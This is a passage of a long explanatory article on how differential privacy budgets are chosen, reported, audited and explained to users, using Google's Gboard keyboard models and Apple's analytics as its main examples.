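- An ε of up to 1 gives strong formal protection, often at a large cost in accuracy.
- An ε of up to 10 gives reasonable protection for many applications.
- Above 10, the formal guarantee is weak or worthless, and an operator needs other evidence, such as tests with simulated attacks.

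The tiers apply to user-level privacy and to datasets that differ by one added or removed user. Some papers instead compare datasets in which one user's data replaces another's, and under that definition the same ε is a roughly twice as strong guarantee.

For Gaussian noise, one can translate the limits into the success rate of the best attacker who starts from even odds. The table includes ε = 4, which several experts in a study described below consider a good maximum.

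| ε | Success rate if δ = 10^(−5) | Success rate if δ = 10^(−9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 4 | 68% | 63% |
| 10 | 84% | 78% |

The guide justifies the limit of 10 on the grounds that developers already use it widely and that complex models tend to remain accurate enough at about that level. It does not derive the limit from any theory of acceptable harm, and it acknowledges that at ε = 10 one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000.

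The guide's main defence of large epsilons is that they stop many attacks in practice. In one experiment it cites, a language model memorised much less even at an ε of 10^9, and in another, an ε of 320 made extracting training data 15 times less successful. But those attackers were trying to reconstruct whole texts and knew little about the data. According to the guide, attackers who know almost everything and only have to decide whether one record was present come close to the theoretical limit in tests.

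The tiers do not fix δ, so a model can also change tiers if δ is chosen differently, even though its noise stays the same. Gboard's model for Portugal has an ε of 13.69 at δ = 10^(−10), which puts it in the weakest tier. At δ = 10^(−5), the same model has an ε of about 9.6 and would count as reasonable. The guide advises keeping δ well below one divided by the number of contributors, so 10^(−5) is too large for this model's roughly 800,000 phones. A reader who saw only "ε = 9.6" could not tell that δ was too large.

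#### Is choosing epsilon the real obstacle?

Cyffers thinks the debate over the right ε is harmful because companies can cite it as a reason to avoid differential privacy and choose methods that offer no guarantee. But the underlying difficulty, judging how much a leak would matter in a given context, is the same for every method.

Cyffers also argues that a large ε can be harmless when there are many possible answers. Suppose a phone reports its owner's favourite emoji out of 3,790. In the version of randomised response that Cyffers describes, the phone sends the true emoji with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With an ε of 1.1, as in the coin-flip survey, it would send a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. To send the true one 75% of the time, it needs an ε of about 9.3.

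At ε = 9.3, an observer with no idea which emoji to expect would still be wrong a quarter of the time. But if the observer has already narrowed the choice to two equally likely emoji and the phone reports one of them, the observer can be 99.99% sure that it is the true one. The large ε is harmless only against people who know little about the owner, and differential privacy is supposed to work against everyone.

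Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) make the same point more cautiously in *Differential Privacy in Practice*. They compare two ways of finding out how many people floss regularly. One publishes each person's name and habits, and the other publishes only the exact total. Neither adds noise, so ε is infinite for both, though the first reveals far more. They conclude that small values of ε all mean much the same thing, but that readers can learn little from a large value unless they know what the system publishes.

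Cyffers is more convincing in warning that developers can lower ε by changing what they count. Suppose 6,500 phones each add enough noise for an ε of 8 against the server. Against someone who sees only the sum, the combined noise gives an ε of about 0.1, because ε falls by roughly the square root of the number of phones. Both figures describe the same updates with the same noise. Unless secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates, publishing only the 0.1 would hide how much weaker each phone's protection is against the server. Cyffers therefore considers what the budget includes, and how long it lasts, more important than its exact value.

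For the keyboard models this seems right. Counting ten years of training runs instead of one run raises ε from 4.7 to 36.7, a far larger change than any dispute over accounting methods would make. Differences within the usual range still matter, though. At δ = 10^(−5), raising ε from 1 to 10 takes the best attacker from barely better than chance to right five times out of six.

### What experts would put on a label

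Several researchers want a standard label for differential privacy, similar to the nutrition label on food. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experts from ten organisations between May and August 2024 about what such a label should contain. Eleven of the experts lived in the United States, and six had played key roles in industry deployments.

Their answers fell into nine categories:

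1. the privacy parameters, such as ε, δ and ρ;
2. the unit of privacy;
3. how accurate the results remain;
4. the mechanism, for example the type of noise;
5. technical settings such as the clipping length;
6. where the noise enters and whom users have to trust;
7. the results of simulated attacks;
8. an interpretation of the guarantee, such as an attacker's error rates;
9. other matters, including the purpose of the release and the software used.

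Dibia and colleagues report that the experts agreed on the importance of ε, δ and the unit of privacy but differed over who needs to see them. Eight of the ten experts who rated ε for a general audience considered it important, compared with six of eight for the unit of privacy and one of three for δ. One expert hoped that a label would force companies to admit when "user-level" really means device-level, as it does for Gboard.

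The experts agreed much less on normal values for ε, with suggestions ranging from 0.001 to 20. Five regarded 4 or less as common or ideal. Two found values up to 10 reasonable, although one of them called anything above 10 "basically no privacy". Another would accept up to 20 for data with many attributes, but thought more than 1 or 2 was too much for simple data.

Most suggested values of δ were tiny, but one expert proposed 1 divided by the square root of the number of people. With the 4.2 million phones behind the Spanish keyboard model, that would be about 1 in 2,000. A system that exposed each owner's data completely with that probability would satisfy the definition and expose about 2,000 people. The keyboard models don't fail this way, but a label with such a δ wouldn't rule it out.

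Dibia and colleagues put "time frame of guarantee" and "budget reset" under privacy parameters in an appendix list of everything the experts mentioned. Neither is one of the paper's nine categories, and the experts did not rate the importance of either one separately, though one expert proposed units of privacy that last from a day to a quarter. A designer who worked from the nine categories could still produce a label that gives the correct ε without specifying whether it covers a day, a training run or a lifetime.

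The paper includes a prototype label, based on a Wikimedia data release, that Dibia and colleagues describe as exploratory. It has the two layers they had suggested to the experts, a simple one for the public and a detailed one for specialists. Ten experts liked the idea, but most of them were unsure how to explain the contents to people outside the field. The twelve interviews can show which facts specialists look for, but not that a label would help anyone else.

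### Public registries

A label describes one system. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed collecting such descriptions in a public *Epsilon Registry*. In 2016 they had interviewed 11 people at all seven organisations they knew were using differential privacy. One interviewee was considering an ε of 1, 2 or 4 over a year. Another had a total ε of 0.1 and called the choice arbitrary. Most of the organisations had prioritised the usefulness of the data and then looked for an ε that allowed it.

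For each dataset, the registry would list how information could leak, the unit of privacy, the ε for each unit, the variant of differential privacy and the reasons for these choices. It would also list the *burn rate*, which is the total privacy loss per user in a given period, and the loss at which the operator would permanently stop using the data, if there is such a limit. The burn rate of Apple's 2016 system on the Mac could have been as high as 16 a day.

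Dwork and colleagues wanted the entries to let experts identify companies that advertise differential privacy but use a very large ε or keep resetting the budget. They did not expect the general public to understand the entries. They also doubted that companies would volunteer the information, so they called for a law requiring companies to disclose it.

Existing registries are voluntary. Desfontaines has kept a list of deployments on his blog since 2021. A larger public registry opened in September 2025, based on a prototype by the company Oblivious and developed with OpenDP, an open-source project at Harvard. OpenDP says on the registry's website that the registry is meant particularly for practitioners. A paper released at the same time, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), proposed that NIST host it.

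Much of its design comes from Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. They developed a standard description, the deployment card, and filled it in for 21 real systems from published papers, blog posts and similar material. The card has three levels of transparency:

| Level | What the operator has to disclose |
|---|---|
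| Tier 1 | Name, organisation, purpose, year, region and sector |
| Tier 2 | Also the variant of differential privacy, the unit of privacy, ε or its equivalent, where the noise enters, and whether there will be one release or many |
| Tier 3 | Also whom users have to trust, how losses add up, when the budget resets, and whether there is a final limit |

So a company can have an entry without publishing any ε. At Tier 2, it can publish a small ε for a system that makes many releases without saying when the budget resets. Nanayakkara and colleagues chose the tiers to make registration easier, which is understandable for a voluntary scheme, but the facts needed to calculate a long-term total are optional.

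Even a complete Tier 3 entry describes only one deployment. If a phone contributes to a keyboard model, a speech model and a set of usage statistics, its owner would have to find all three entries and combine them to work out the total privacy loss. Combining them may not be possible if the units of privacy differ.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also had 16 practitioners try the registry. The participants found it useful, but worried about the work of adding entries, the risk of making their own choices public and the quality of others' entries. When asked to plan a new deployment, they based their settings on existing deployments that seemed similar.

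This habit could work against the registry's purpose. Altman and colleagues hope that comparisons will push companies towards stronger protection, and they note that scattered figures are already becoming benchmarks. If most entries have a large ε, a newcomer can cite them to justify a large one too. Whether a registry raises or lowers standards probably depends on whether somebody with influence, such as a regulator, criticises the weak entries.

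### A fuller statement for one model

*How to DP-fy ML* has a checklist for reporting a guarantee. It asks, among other things, who has to be trusted, what the unit of privacy is, which accounting method the developers used and whether its assumptions hold. It also asks which uses of the data the guarantee covers, for instance whether it includes trial runs. With the period added, a statement for Google's English keyboard model could look like this:

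| Item | English keyboard model |
|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | One device, so protection is weaker for people with several |
| What the figure covers | One training run |
| Guarantee | ρ = 0.215, equivalent to μ = 0.66; ε = 4.7 at δ = 10^(−10) |
| Noise | Gaussian, correlated between rounds, with no reduction for random sampling |
| Whom users have to trust | The makers of the trusted hardware, and those who check the programs it runs |
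| Best attacker's success from even odds | 63% |
| Total across models, and when it resets | Not stated |

The last row matters most to a phone's owner. After four such models, the best attacker could succeed 74% of the time, and after forty, 98% of the time.

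## Whether outsiders can check the stated budget

Google's figure of ρ = 0.215 for its English keyboard model is correct only if the mathematical proof fits the training method, the software carries out that method without errors, and Google ran that software on the phones' data. Anyone with the right training can check a published proof. Outsiders need at least a copy of the software to test it, and they normally can't see what happens on a company's servers.

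Proofs can contain mistakes. In 2021, the developers of DP-FTRL corrected one about using the same phone more than once in training. A more common problem is that the proof is correct but covers a slightly different procedure from the one the software follows.

### Proofs for one kind of sampling, software with another

DP-SGD is the standard method for private training on central data. Its accountants mostly assume Poisson sampling, in which every record enters each batch independently. Most software instead shuffles the records once per pass and cuts the list into batches of equal size. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) explains that shuffling is easier to run at scale but harder to analyse. Many developers therefore shuffle the data and report the ε for Poisson sampling.

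The difference matters because shuffling uses every record exactly once per pass, whereas Poisson sampling at the same average rate leaves out about 37% of records in a given pass, and an observer can't tell which. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in the worst case, where all other records push the result in the opposite direction from the target record, so its batch stands out. For one pass of 100 batches with a noise multiplier of 1, the Poisson calculation gives ε = 0.73 at δ = 10^(−5). Their attack showed that shuffling's true ε is at least 4.01. If the observer knew which batch held the record, ε would be about 4.4, so shuffling adds very little privacy in this case.

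They then tested 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. About two-thirds showed a substantial gap. The table gives the largest gap they found for each of four datasets:

| Training data | Stated ε | ε with shuffling is at least |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
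| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

One record can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely at ε = 3, and up to about 340,000 times as likely at ε = 12.73. Annamalai and colleagues did not attack the published models, and an attacker with no control over the other records would learn less. But differential privacy has to hold in the worst case, so an ε of 3 is not a valid guarantee for these settings if the software shuffles.

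Some code shuffles incorrectly. It forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order, so the same records always stay together. With this variant, when the stated ε was 0.1, the actual ε was at least 1.00.

Developers can change either the sampling they run or the privacy calculation so that the two match. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, show how to run true Poisson sampling on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives a tight privacy calculation for a scheme closer to shuffling. Google's keyboard figures avoid the problem because they include no reduction for random sampling.

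### Errors in the software

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They stopped at the first error in each implementation, so there may be more.

One was an accounting error in MOSTLY AI's software for generating synthetic data. For some numeric columns, the program makes two noisy calculations, one to estimate the range of the values and one to find values common enough to keep. Each uses the full ε, but the program counts it only once, so a reported ε of 1 is really 2. In SmartNoise SQL, by contrast, a missing logarithm in the privacy odometer made the software report more privacy loss than necessary.

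To find such errors, Cebere and colleagues run a program twice, on datasets that differ by one person. Their tool records every noisy value the program produces in the first run and feeds those values back to it in the second. Everything the program computes from those values alone should be the same in both runs. If something differs, private data has reached a part of the program where no noise protects it. The tool also checks whether one person's data changes the input to any noise step by more than the developer declared.

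This method requires the source code, which Apple has not published for the programs that add noise to its usage statistics. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, therefore reverse-engineered the programs in two versions of macOS. They found violations in five of the nine mechanisms they tested, affecting 87% of data collection in macOS Sonoma and 68% in the later Sequoia.

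One cause was that computers store fractions with a limited number of digits. As a result, some noisy results can arise from one true value but not from another, which reveals the true value. Every mechanism that used noise stored this way failed to meet its advertised guarantee. In other cases, Apple's settings had turned off the noise that the device was supposed to add before secure aggregation. Chourasia and colleagues also found leaked iPhone logs on the internet and could recover website domains and information about emoji use from them.

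They could do this because Apple's program runs on users' own computers. Outsiders can't use the same approach to see what a program on Apple's or Google's servers does.

### Testing a budget with planted examples

Researchers can also test a stated budget through empirical auditing, which can reveal a violation without identifying the error behind it. They add a random subset of known examples, called canaries, to the training data, then try to tell from the results which ones the training used. If they succeed more often than the stated ε allows, the guarantee is false.

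Let a be the highest plausible rate of false positives, given the number of trials, and b the highest plausible rate of false negatives. The audit then shows that ε is at least

ln((1 − b − δ)/a),

or the same expression with a and b exchanged, if that is larger. Suppose an auditor wrongly reports an absent canary at most 1% of the time and misses a planted one at most 50% of the time. Then ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9, and a stated ε of 3 can't be right.

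The number of trials limits what an audit can show. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and correctly guesses which models had the canary every time. At 95% confidence, each error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit can't prove that ε is above 5.8, even if the training added no noise.

Retraining a keyboard model thousands of times would take far too much computation. Newer methods therefore insert many canaries in a single training run and treat each as a separate trial.

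Galen Andrew and colleagues designed an audit of this kind for federated learning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), they insert many artificial updates, called canaries, into each round. Every canary points in a random direction, which they compare with the direction of the noisy result. In a model with 1.3 million parameters, like Google's first private Spanish one, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.0009. If the canaries align with the result much more closely than that, they have left a detectable trace. Each canary stands in for a whole device's update, so the audit tests device-level privacy.

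Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, get much more out of a single run:

1. At each training step, they measure how far the noisy update points in a canary's direction.
2. They add up these measurements over all T steps and divide by √T, which gives one score per canary.
3. The scores of absent canaries form a bell curve around zero. Those of planted canaries form one around √T·q·C, where q is the chance that a step uses the canary and C is the clipping length.
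4. They estimate both curves and calculate the lowest ε that is compatible with the scores.

Earlier methods turned each score into a yes or a no, which discarded the strength of the evidence. For an image classifier with a stated ε of 8, the new method shows that ε is at least 6.7. Two earlier methods give lower bounds of 4.7 and 3.3.

Agrawal and colleagues also extend their method to the kind of correlated noise that Google's keyboard models use. But the auditor has to see the noisy update at every step, so an outsider would need the operator's cooperation. The result depends on the scores following bell curves, which the researchers prove only under simplifying assumptions. One of these is that other people's data does not push the model in the canary's direction.

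### Why a low result proves little

If an audit finds a lower bound on ε that is above the stated value, the stated value is almost certainly wrong. A lower bound below the stated value doesn't confirm it, because the audit's attack may have been weak.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) shows that an audit's result depends on the choice of canaries, the examples planted in the training data. At a stated ε of 8, random canaries gave a lower bound on ε of about 0.15, while canaries designed to be easy to detect gave 0.39. At a stated ε of 2, random canaries gave 0.13, so an audit using them could hardly distinguish between the two budgets.

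Results also vary by chance. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), lower bounds for an image classifier with a stated ε of 10 averaged less than 1 over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. At a stated ε of 1, every method compared gave a result close to zero.

The shuffling experiments show that a weak audit can miss a real violation. When Annamalai and colleagues planted only the target record, their estimate of ε stayed below the stated value in every setting they tried. When they also controlled one more record in each batch, they found that the true ε was at least 3.46 for a stated value of 1.

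Even the best audit can miss errors. If Agrawal and colleagues' method always recovered 84% of the true value, as it did at ε = 8, the true ε would have to exceed 9.5 before the audit's estimate exceeded a stated 8. A good result also applies only to the run that the auditor tested, so an operator could pass an audit and then use less noise in the run that produces the released model.

### How a phone can know which program will run

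Google's newest keyboard system is designed to rule this out. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, set out the general architecture, and Daly and colleagues describe the version that trains keyboard models:

1. Google writes the training program and puts it in an access policy, a file that specifies what may be done with the uploaded data. The policy also contains digital fingerprints of the software that will run the program.
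2. Google publishes the policy in a public log.
3. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the log contains both this policy and the software of the key service, which manages the encryption keys and itself runs in trusted hardware.
4. The phone encrypts its data with a key from the key service and ties the data to the policy.
5. The key service gives the decryption key only to trusted hardware that proves it is running the software in the policy. That software runs only the program in the policy.

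Anyone can compile the published source code and compare the fingerprint of the result with the one in the policy. If they match, the published code is the code that can open the data. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) say in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that the log is designed so that nobody can alter past entries. Google has published a guide to checking the records.

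They also give the example of Gboard, which looks for new words that many people type. Under the earlier method, each phone added its own noise, and the guarantee against a server that looked at individual reports was only ε = 10 per device per day. In the new system, a published program adds the noise after combining the data, and the guarantee is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. The second figure is far lower because the hardware is supposed to prevent the server from looking at individual reports. All guarantees of this kind depend on trusted hardware, which currently has known security limits.

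The phone checks that the policy is public, not that the program in it protects privacy. If Google published a policy with far too little noise, anyone who read the program in the log could see this, but the phone could still upload its data.

Google can also keep parts of the process private and out of the log. While it runs, the program can load settings and secret code that processes each person's data separately. Outsiders can still check the guarantee if the public program clips each device's contribution after the secret code has run, because clipping limits the contribution whatever that code did.

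### The cap in the published program

If settings such as the noise multiplier are not public, an outsider can't calculate ρ for a particular run. With the cap of 0.58 in Daly and colleagues' sample policy, the outsider doesn't need to, because the program calculates ρ from the settings it has received and stops if the result is higher than the cap.

A reader of such a program can be sure only that ρ is at most 0.58, which corresponds to an ε of about 7.9 at δ = 10^(−10). Google states a ρ of 0.215 for the English model, or an ε of 4.7. If the English model ran under the same cap, outsiders could use the log to confirm the weaker guarantee but would have to trust Google for the stronger one. Google could fix this by setting the cap just above the ρ it plans to use.

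The cap also relies on the program using the right formula for ρ. If the formula were wrong, for example because it overlooked repeated uses of the same phone, the hardware would still run it as written. Specialists can find such an error because the program is public, but they have to look for it.

Public caps could also help outsiders calculate a maximum for the total privacy loss across models, which Google does not state. If the log contained four programs that could each use the same phone's data once, each with a ρ cap of 0.58, the total ρ could not exceed 2.32, or an ε of about 16.9. To calculate this, an outsider would need to find every policy that applies to the phone and know how many times the phone can upload data under each.

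### Stopping a second release

A cap on ρ is not enough if the operator can run the same training step several times and average out the noise. Releasing one result ten times, with fresh noise each time, would multiply its ρ by ten.

Reusing the same noise would not solve the problem. Eichner and colleagues point out that an operator who controls the inputs could run a calculation once with Alice's data and once without it. Subtracting one result from the other would cancel the identical noise and leave Alice's contribution.

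The key service therefore keeps a record of each program's progress. A program can release a result only if the key service updates this record in the same step. After a crash, the trusted hardware checks the record and will not restart the program from any point before the latest release. This enforces the limit in the earlier example of a crash in round 206. An operator can't bypass this check by restoring an old backup, because the record is not part of the backup.

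An operator could also mix Alice's contribution with thousands of fake ones, then subtract the fake ones from the sum to recover hers. Secure aggregation alone does not prevent this. In the new system, the program clips Alice's contribution and adds the full amount of noise itself, so her guarantee holds even if every other user is fake.

### Cryptographic and hardware proofs

An operator could instead prove mathematically that it trained a model correctly. A zero-knowledge proof convinces an outsider that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data. This does not require anyone to trust a chip, but it is extremely slow. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, compare the options for training with DP-SGD:

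| Method | Extra cost compared with ordinary private training on a graphics processor |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Can exceed 1,000 times the cost, even for a model with 10 million parameters |
| All training inside a trusted general-purpose processor | 8 to 9.2 times the time for language models |
| Training on an ordinary graphics processor, with random checks by trusted hardware | 4.4% to 14.9% more time for language models |

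When Daly and colleagues described Google's new system, the largest model Google had trained in it also had ten million parameters. If a proof made a three-week training run 1,000 times slower, the run would take more than 57 years.

The third method, which Ge and colleagues developed, is fast because the trusted hardware repeats only some of the work. In each step, the graphics processor calculates and clips the updates and commits to the result. The trusted hardware reveals the noise for that step only after this commitment, so the operator can't adjust the result to cancel the noise. The hardware later recalculates a random 10% of the steps. If an operator falsified 50 steps outright, the checks would catch at least one with a probability of 99.5%. With five falsified steps, the probability would be only 41%, so the certificate is much weaker evidence against occasional cheating.

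Neither cryptography nor hardware can show that the privacy calculation is correct. Cebere and colleagues make this point about zero-knowledge proofs, which show only that the operator ran the intended algorithm. If that algorithm shuffles its data but ε is calculated for Poisson sampling, the stated ε would be wrong even if the proof were valid.

### What a phone's owner gains

Very few phone owners will read a training program or check how it calculates ρ, but they can still benefit if specialists do, because the phone encrypts its data only for programs in the public log. If the hardware is secure and the keyboard app really checks that the program is in the log, Google can't show auditors one program and use another on the same uploads. Specialists can also examine the app, though this takes considerable effort.

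The log also makes it harder to weaken a guarantee quietly. In 2017, Tang and colleagues warned that Apple could raise its privacy loss per record or start collecting new kinds of data without anyone's knowledge. In Google's system, raising a cap from 0.58 to 2 would require a new public policy, which anyone could compare with the old one. Outsiders could then identify exactly which uploads the change affected.

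These benefits depend on specialists reading the programs, and on how soon they do. Phones upload data without waiting for a review, and a program can be in the log without anyone having examined it. Apple's system had been in use for almost ten years when Chourasia and colleagues published the errors they had found, and Macs with the faulty versions had already sent their data.

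## What users are told now and what they understand

What most phone owners know about privacy budgets comes from settings screens and help pages, where Google and Apple write very little about them.

### What Google and Apple tell users

As of June 2026, Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* says that federated learning is on by default in its keyboard. The page doesn't mention differential privacy, although Google has trained all of Gboard's current federated language models with it.

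Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) covers usage data from devices, and its *iCloud Analytics & Privacy* (2025) covers data in online accounts, including snippets of email. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* describes how federated learning helps devices recognise the words "Hey Google". Google also uses federated learning to improve suggested replies in its Messages app, which it explains on a separate help page.

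| Service | Does the text name differential privacy? | Default setting | Taps to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | No | On | 7 |
| Apple Device Analytics | Yes | Apple asks during set-up | 4 |
| Apple iCloud Analytics | Yes | Not stated | 4 |
| Google Messages | No | On | 5 |
| Google Assistant | No | Off | 3 |

The taps include opening the app or the phone's settings and flipping the switch. Gboard's privacy menu is quicker to open from the keyboard.

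None of the five texts states the unit of privacy, the period a budget covers, or the strength of the guarantee, whether as ε or any other measure. Google does give exact numbers on other matters. For instance, it tells Assistant users that a device may store up to 20 recordings a day of sounds that almost activated it, and that it keeps them for at most 63 days.

The missing numbers are public, but in places meant for specialists. Google Research's blog post *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives ε = 8.9 at δ = 10^(−10) for the first Spanish keyboard model. In another post, *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, Google Research lists "data usage disclosures and configuration controls" among its recent progress. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives the ε per contribution and the daily limits, but a user would have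 to find it and multiply the two to get the daily budget.

#### Where the wording can mislead

On its Gboard help page, Google says that federated learning doesn't send Google the text people speak or type. This is true of the earlier system, but in the newest one, phones encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted hardware. Someone who had read the page would not expect that.

On its page about Messages, Google says the combined summaries from thousands of phones "can't reveal your conversations or content to Google or anyone else". The only protection it describes there is secure aggregation, which isn't enough to support that claim, because researchers have reconstructed other people's text from combined updates (see the first section). Their attack may not work against Messages, and Google may also add noise there.

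Apple says it either doesn't log personal data, protects it with techniques "such as differential privacy", or removes it from reports before sending them. A reader can't tell which applies to a given piece of data. Apple also says it may link usage data from several devices on one account, in a way that doesn't identify the owner. It doesn't say whether its privacy limits then apply to each device or to the person.

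One switch can also cover more than its description suggests. Apple has announced that people who opt in to Device Analytics will help improve email summaries, through a method in which Apple never collects or reads their emails. Apple doesn't mention email in the Device Analytics text.

### What people take from a short description

In *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles tested the kinds of descriptions of differential privacy that most people are likely to come across. They collected 76 descriptions from companies, news outlets and academic papers, sorted them into six themes, and chose or wrote one short description for each theme. One called differential privacy the "gold standard" of data protection, another mentioned that Apple and Uber use it, and a third promised "almost no risk" to people who contribute data.

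They recruited 1,208 Americans through Amazon's crowdwork platform. Participants imagined that a campaign for open pay had asked for their salary, or that a medical charity had asked for their health records. Some read nothing about privacy and the others read one of the six descriptions. All then said whether they would share the data and whether various leaks could happen, for example through hackers, a court order or published charts.

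Every description made people more confident that at least one kind of leak was impossible. For readers of the "gold standard" sentence, the odds of believing that hackers could not get their data were 1.9 times as high as for people who had read no description. For readers of the "almost no risk" sentence, they were 2.6 times as high. (If half of one group believes something, odds twice as high mean that two-thirds of the other group does.)

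Whether these readers were right depends on where the noise is added, because a hacker can steal the original data under central noise but not under local noise. The six descriptions didn't say which kind the organisation used, and neither did most of the 76 real ones. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), an overview by experts in the field, similarly criticises the phrase "gold standard" for inspiring confidence without telling people anything about the guarantee.

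None of the descriptions measurably changed people's willingness to share, perhaps because a given reader was unlikely to see one that addressed their main worry. In a separate survey, 1,216 people were asked which leaks they would want to know more about before sharing their data. Sharing with third parties was chosen by 60% and hackers by 52%. Only 41% chose published charts, the one leak on the list that differential privacy prevents with either kind of noise.

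In the same survey, Cummings and colleagues told each person that the leaks they worried about carried no risk, the same risk as a break-in to their bank account within a year, or a higher risk. Among people worried about hackers, the odds of sharing were three times as high with no risk as with the highest risk, and about twice as high with the middle risk. For court orders and third parties, only "no risk" made a measurable difference.

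This gives companies a reason to prefer absolute wording such as "can't reveal", which differential privacy can't justify because any result accurate enough to be useful leaves some risk.

#### A conflicting result

An earlier study did find that differential privacy made people more willing to share. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments about a health app. People understood descriptions of the consequences, such as what happens if someone breaks into the company's database, better than descriptions of the definition or the process. With the descriptions of consequences, they were also more willing to share under local noise than under central noise.

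Cummings and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to method. Xiong and colleagues used longer descriptions and excluded people who twice failed a question about what they had read, so their results show how people decide once they have understood an explanation. The later study is closer to what happens when someone glances at a sentence on a phone.

### Telling people who can see their data

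Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, looked for clear ways to explain the difference between local and central noise. They first interviewed 24 Americans about metaphors, diagrams, and labels like those on food. Diagrams did worst. Five of the eight people who saw one called it confusing. Two of the four who saw the diagram for central noise thought the "privacy barrier" would stop hackers, although the diagram showed the hacker on the unprotected side.

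Many participants thought of encryption, and one asked what type the system used. This comparison can mislead because differential privacy, unlike encryption, deliberately lets a limited amount of information through. Another participant described plausible deniability quite well, comparing the data to a rotten egg from an unknown hen and concluding, "I can't blame the chicken."

Smart and colleagues then dropped the diagrams and tested the other formats on 698 people, using the medical charity scenario. Their label was a table of five groups who might want the data:

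- people who see published charts;
- hackers;
- police with a court order;
- the charity's own staff;
- organisations that work with the charity.

For each group, it stated whether its members might be able to see a person's information with and without the protection. Other participants read a short account of how the noise works, a metaphor in which the data wears a disguise, or some combination of these. A comparison group read a text by Xiong and colleagues that already explained the consequences.

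People who saw a label answered about one more of the five true-or-false questions correctly than the comparison group. Without a label, neither the metaphor nor the account of the process produced a measurable improvement. These results aren't surprising, because the questions covered exactly the five groups in the label. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that these are the facts people need to know.

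Only the text that combined process and metaphor made people feel they understood more, and it did not measurably increase their correct answers. Across the whole survey, how well people thought they understood had almost no correlation with how well they answered.

Participants also scored about 1.2 points lower with local noise than with central noise. This could reflect general suspicion more than difficulty understanding the idea, since someone who assumed every leak was possible would get four of the five answers right for central noise and none for local noise.

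Trust was higher with local noise, which offers more protection. It was also higher when the label came with the account of the process, with odds about twice those of the comparison group. The label alone had no effect on trust. Smart and colleagues conclude that people need some idea of how a protection works before they believe in it, and many participants asked for this. But the gain in trust disappeared when the researchers added the metaphor to the label and the account of the process, so I would treat the gain as plausible until the study is repeated.

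No format measurably changed how many people would share their records. Many gave reasons that had little to do with the explanation. In their comments, 242 called sharing too risky or their records too private, 151 mentioned the benefits of sharing, and 75 weren't worried about privacy. Smart and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by how many people it persuades. A good explanation of central noise should make a patient who fears the police seeing their records less willing to share them.

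#### The limits of a yes-or-no label

Smart and colleagues wrote a label for local noise that says hackers, police and staff "will not be able to see your information". They assumed a small ε. At ε = 4, a phone that answers a yes-or-no question with local noise sends the true answer 98% of the time, so the label would be false.

A label for Google's newest keyboard system would need different rows, because the answer for staff, hackers and police depends on whether the trusted hardware is secure. Smart and colleagues suggest that labels could be extended to cover such hardware, but they didn't test a label that does.

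#### Metaphors

Metaphors convey the general idea well. Karegar and colleagues compared adding noise to blurring a photograph, where more blur hides more of the person but makes the picture less useful. According to Dibia and colleagues, such metaphors improved understanding but could lead to misinterpretation. Smart and colleagues add that people in that study who associated differential privacy with encryption tended to trust it more, which suggests that a misleading comparison can increase trust. Such metaphors also don't show whether ε is 0.1 or 10.

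### Explaining epsilon with odds or examples

In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues tested ways to explain ε itself. They asked 963 American participants to imagine that their employer was surveying staff about whether they felt supported by their manager. In the scenario, each participant wanted to answer no but feared retaliation. The manager would see only a noisy count of the "no" answers, but already knew that everyone else would answer yes.

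The true count was therefore 0 or 1. With Laplace noise, the manager's best strategy is to conclude that the participant answered no whenever the noisy count is above one half. If the participant didn't answer no, this conclusion is wrong with probability

½ · e^(−ε/2).

If the participant did answer no, the manager misses it with the same probability. This gives the odds that participants saw:

| ε | Reports out of 100 that suggest a no, if the participant doesn't answer no | If the participant answers no |
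|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Each participant outside the two comparison groups saw one value of ε in one of three formats. The first stated the odds in words, and the second added a grid of 100 icons. The third showed ten sample reports, five for each choice, with noisy counts that could be negative or fractional. One comparison group read a description of differential privacy without any ε, and the other read about a survey with no privacy protection.

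To test understanding, the researchers asked whether the manager would be more likely to suspect that the participant had answered "no" if the participant really had, and whether it would be more than twice as likely.

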